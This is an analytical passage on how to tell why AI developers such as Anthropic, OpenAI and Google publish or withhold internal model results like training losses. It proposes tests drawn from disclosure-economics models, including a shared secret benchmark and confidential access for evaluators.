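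Counting disclosures can't measure how much developers conceal, because outsiders mostly learn about internal models when developers choose to talk about them. Before Kaplan's post, outsiders had no loss figures for the last three models in his charts. If Anthropic had said nothing and no employee had spoken to a reporter, a list of known internal models would not have distinguished Anthropic from a developer with nothing new.

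Figures published late can help explain a developer's earlier silence, because a full series shows what the developer was withholding at each date. Suppose Google published its training losses for 2026 in a form that others could compare. If it had been well behind on 22 November, its silence then would fit a fixed disclosure cost or Dye's model. If it had been well ahead, a disclosure cost that rises with capability would be a better explanation. Researchers would need several such cases, since a single developer might have had its own legal or commercial reasons for silence.

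A shared test would show how often developers withhold results because they lack a comparable measure. An independent body could write new text, keep it secret, and let each developer measure its base models on it in bits per byte. Developers that had withheld results for that reason should then publish their scores. Any that still refused would have to be avoiding some harm from disclosure or hiding a poor result.

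Whether a developer gives evaluators confidential access can suggest why it withholds results from the public. A developer that shows METR its full results but doesn't publish them is probably worried about rivals, attackers or investors. One that won't show them even to an evaluator bound to secrecy is more likely to be hiding something from anyone who might judge it. Anthropic has shown METR a great deal but restricted what METR could publish, which suggests the first explanation, at least for information about its research speed.

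The next disappointing model will be the best test of whether OpenAI and Anthropic publish to support an agreement or because their news is good. A company that releases its curve only after a steep fall is behaving like the managers in Verrecchia's model, while one that adds a point every few months, even when it shows no progress, has given up some of its freedom to choose what to disclose. Both companies published after large improvements in 2026, so their behaviour so far fits either description.

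Competitors' reactions would show whether disclosure does the harm that OpenAI expected. If rivals moved researchers and computing power into pretraining after 22 November, that would suggest the chart helped them or made them hurry. Such a change could appear in hiring, chip orders and later loss curves, but rivals that had already noticed OpenAI's progress through its products might have made it without the chart.
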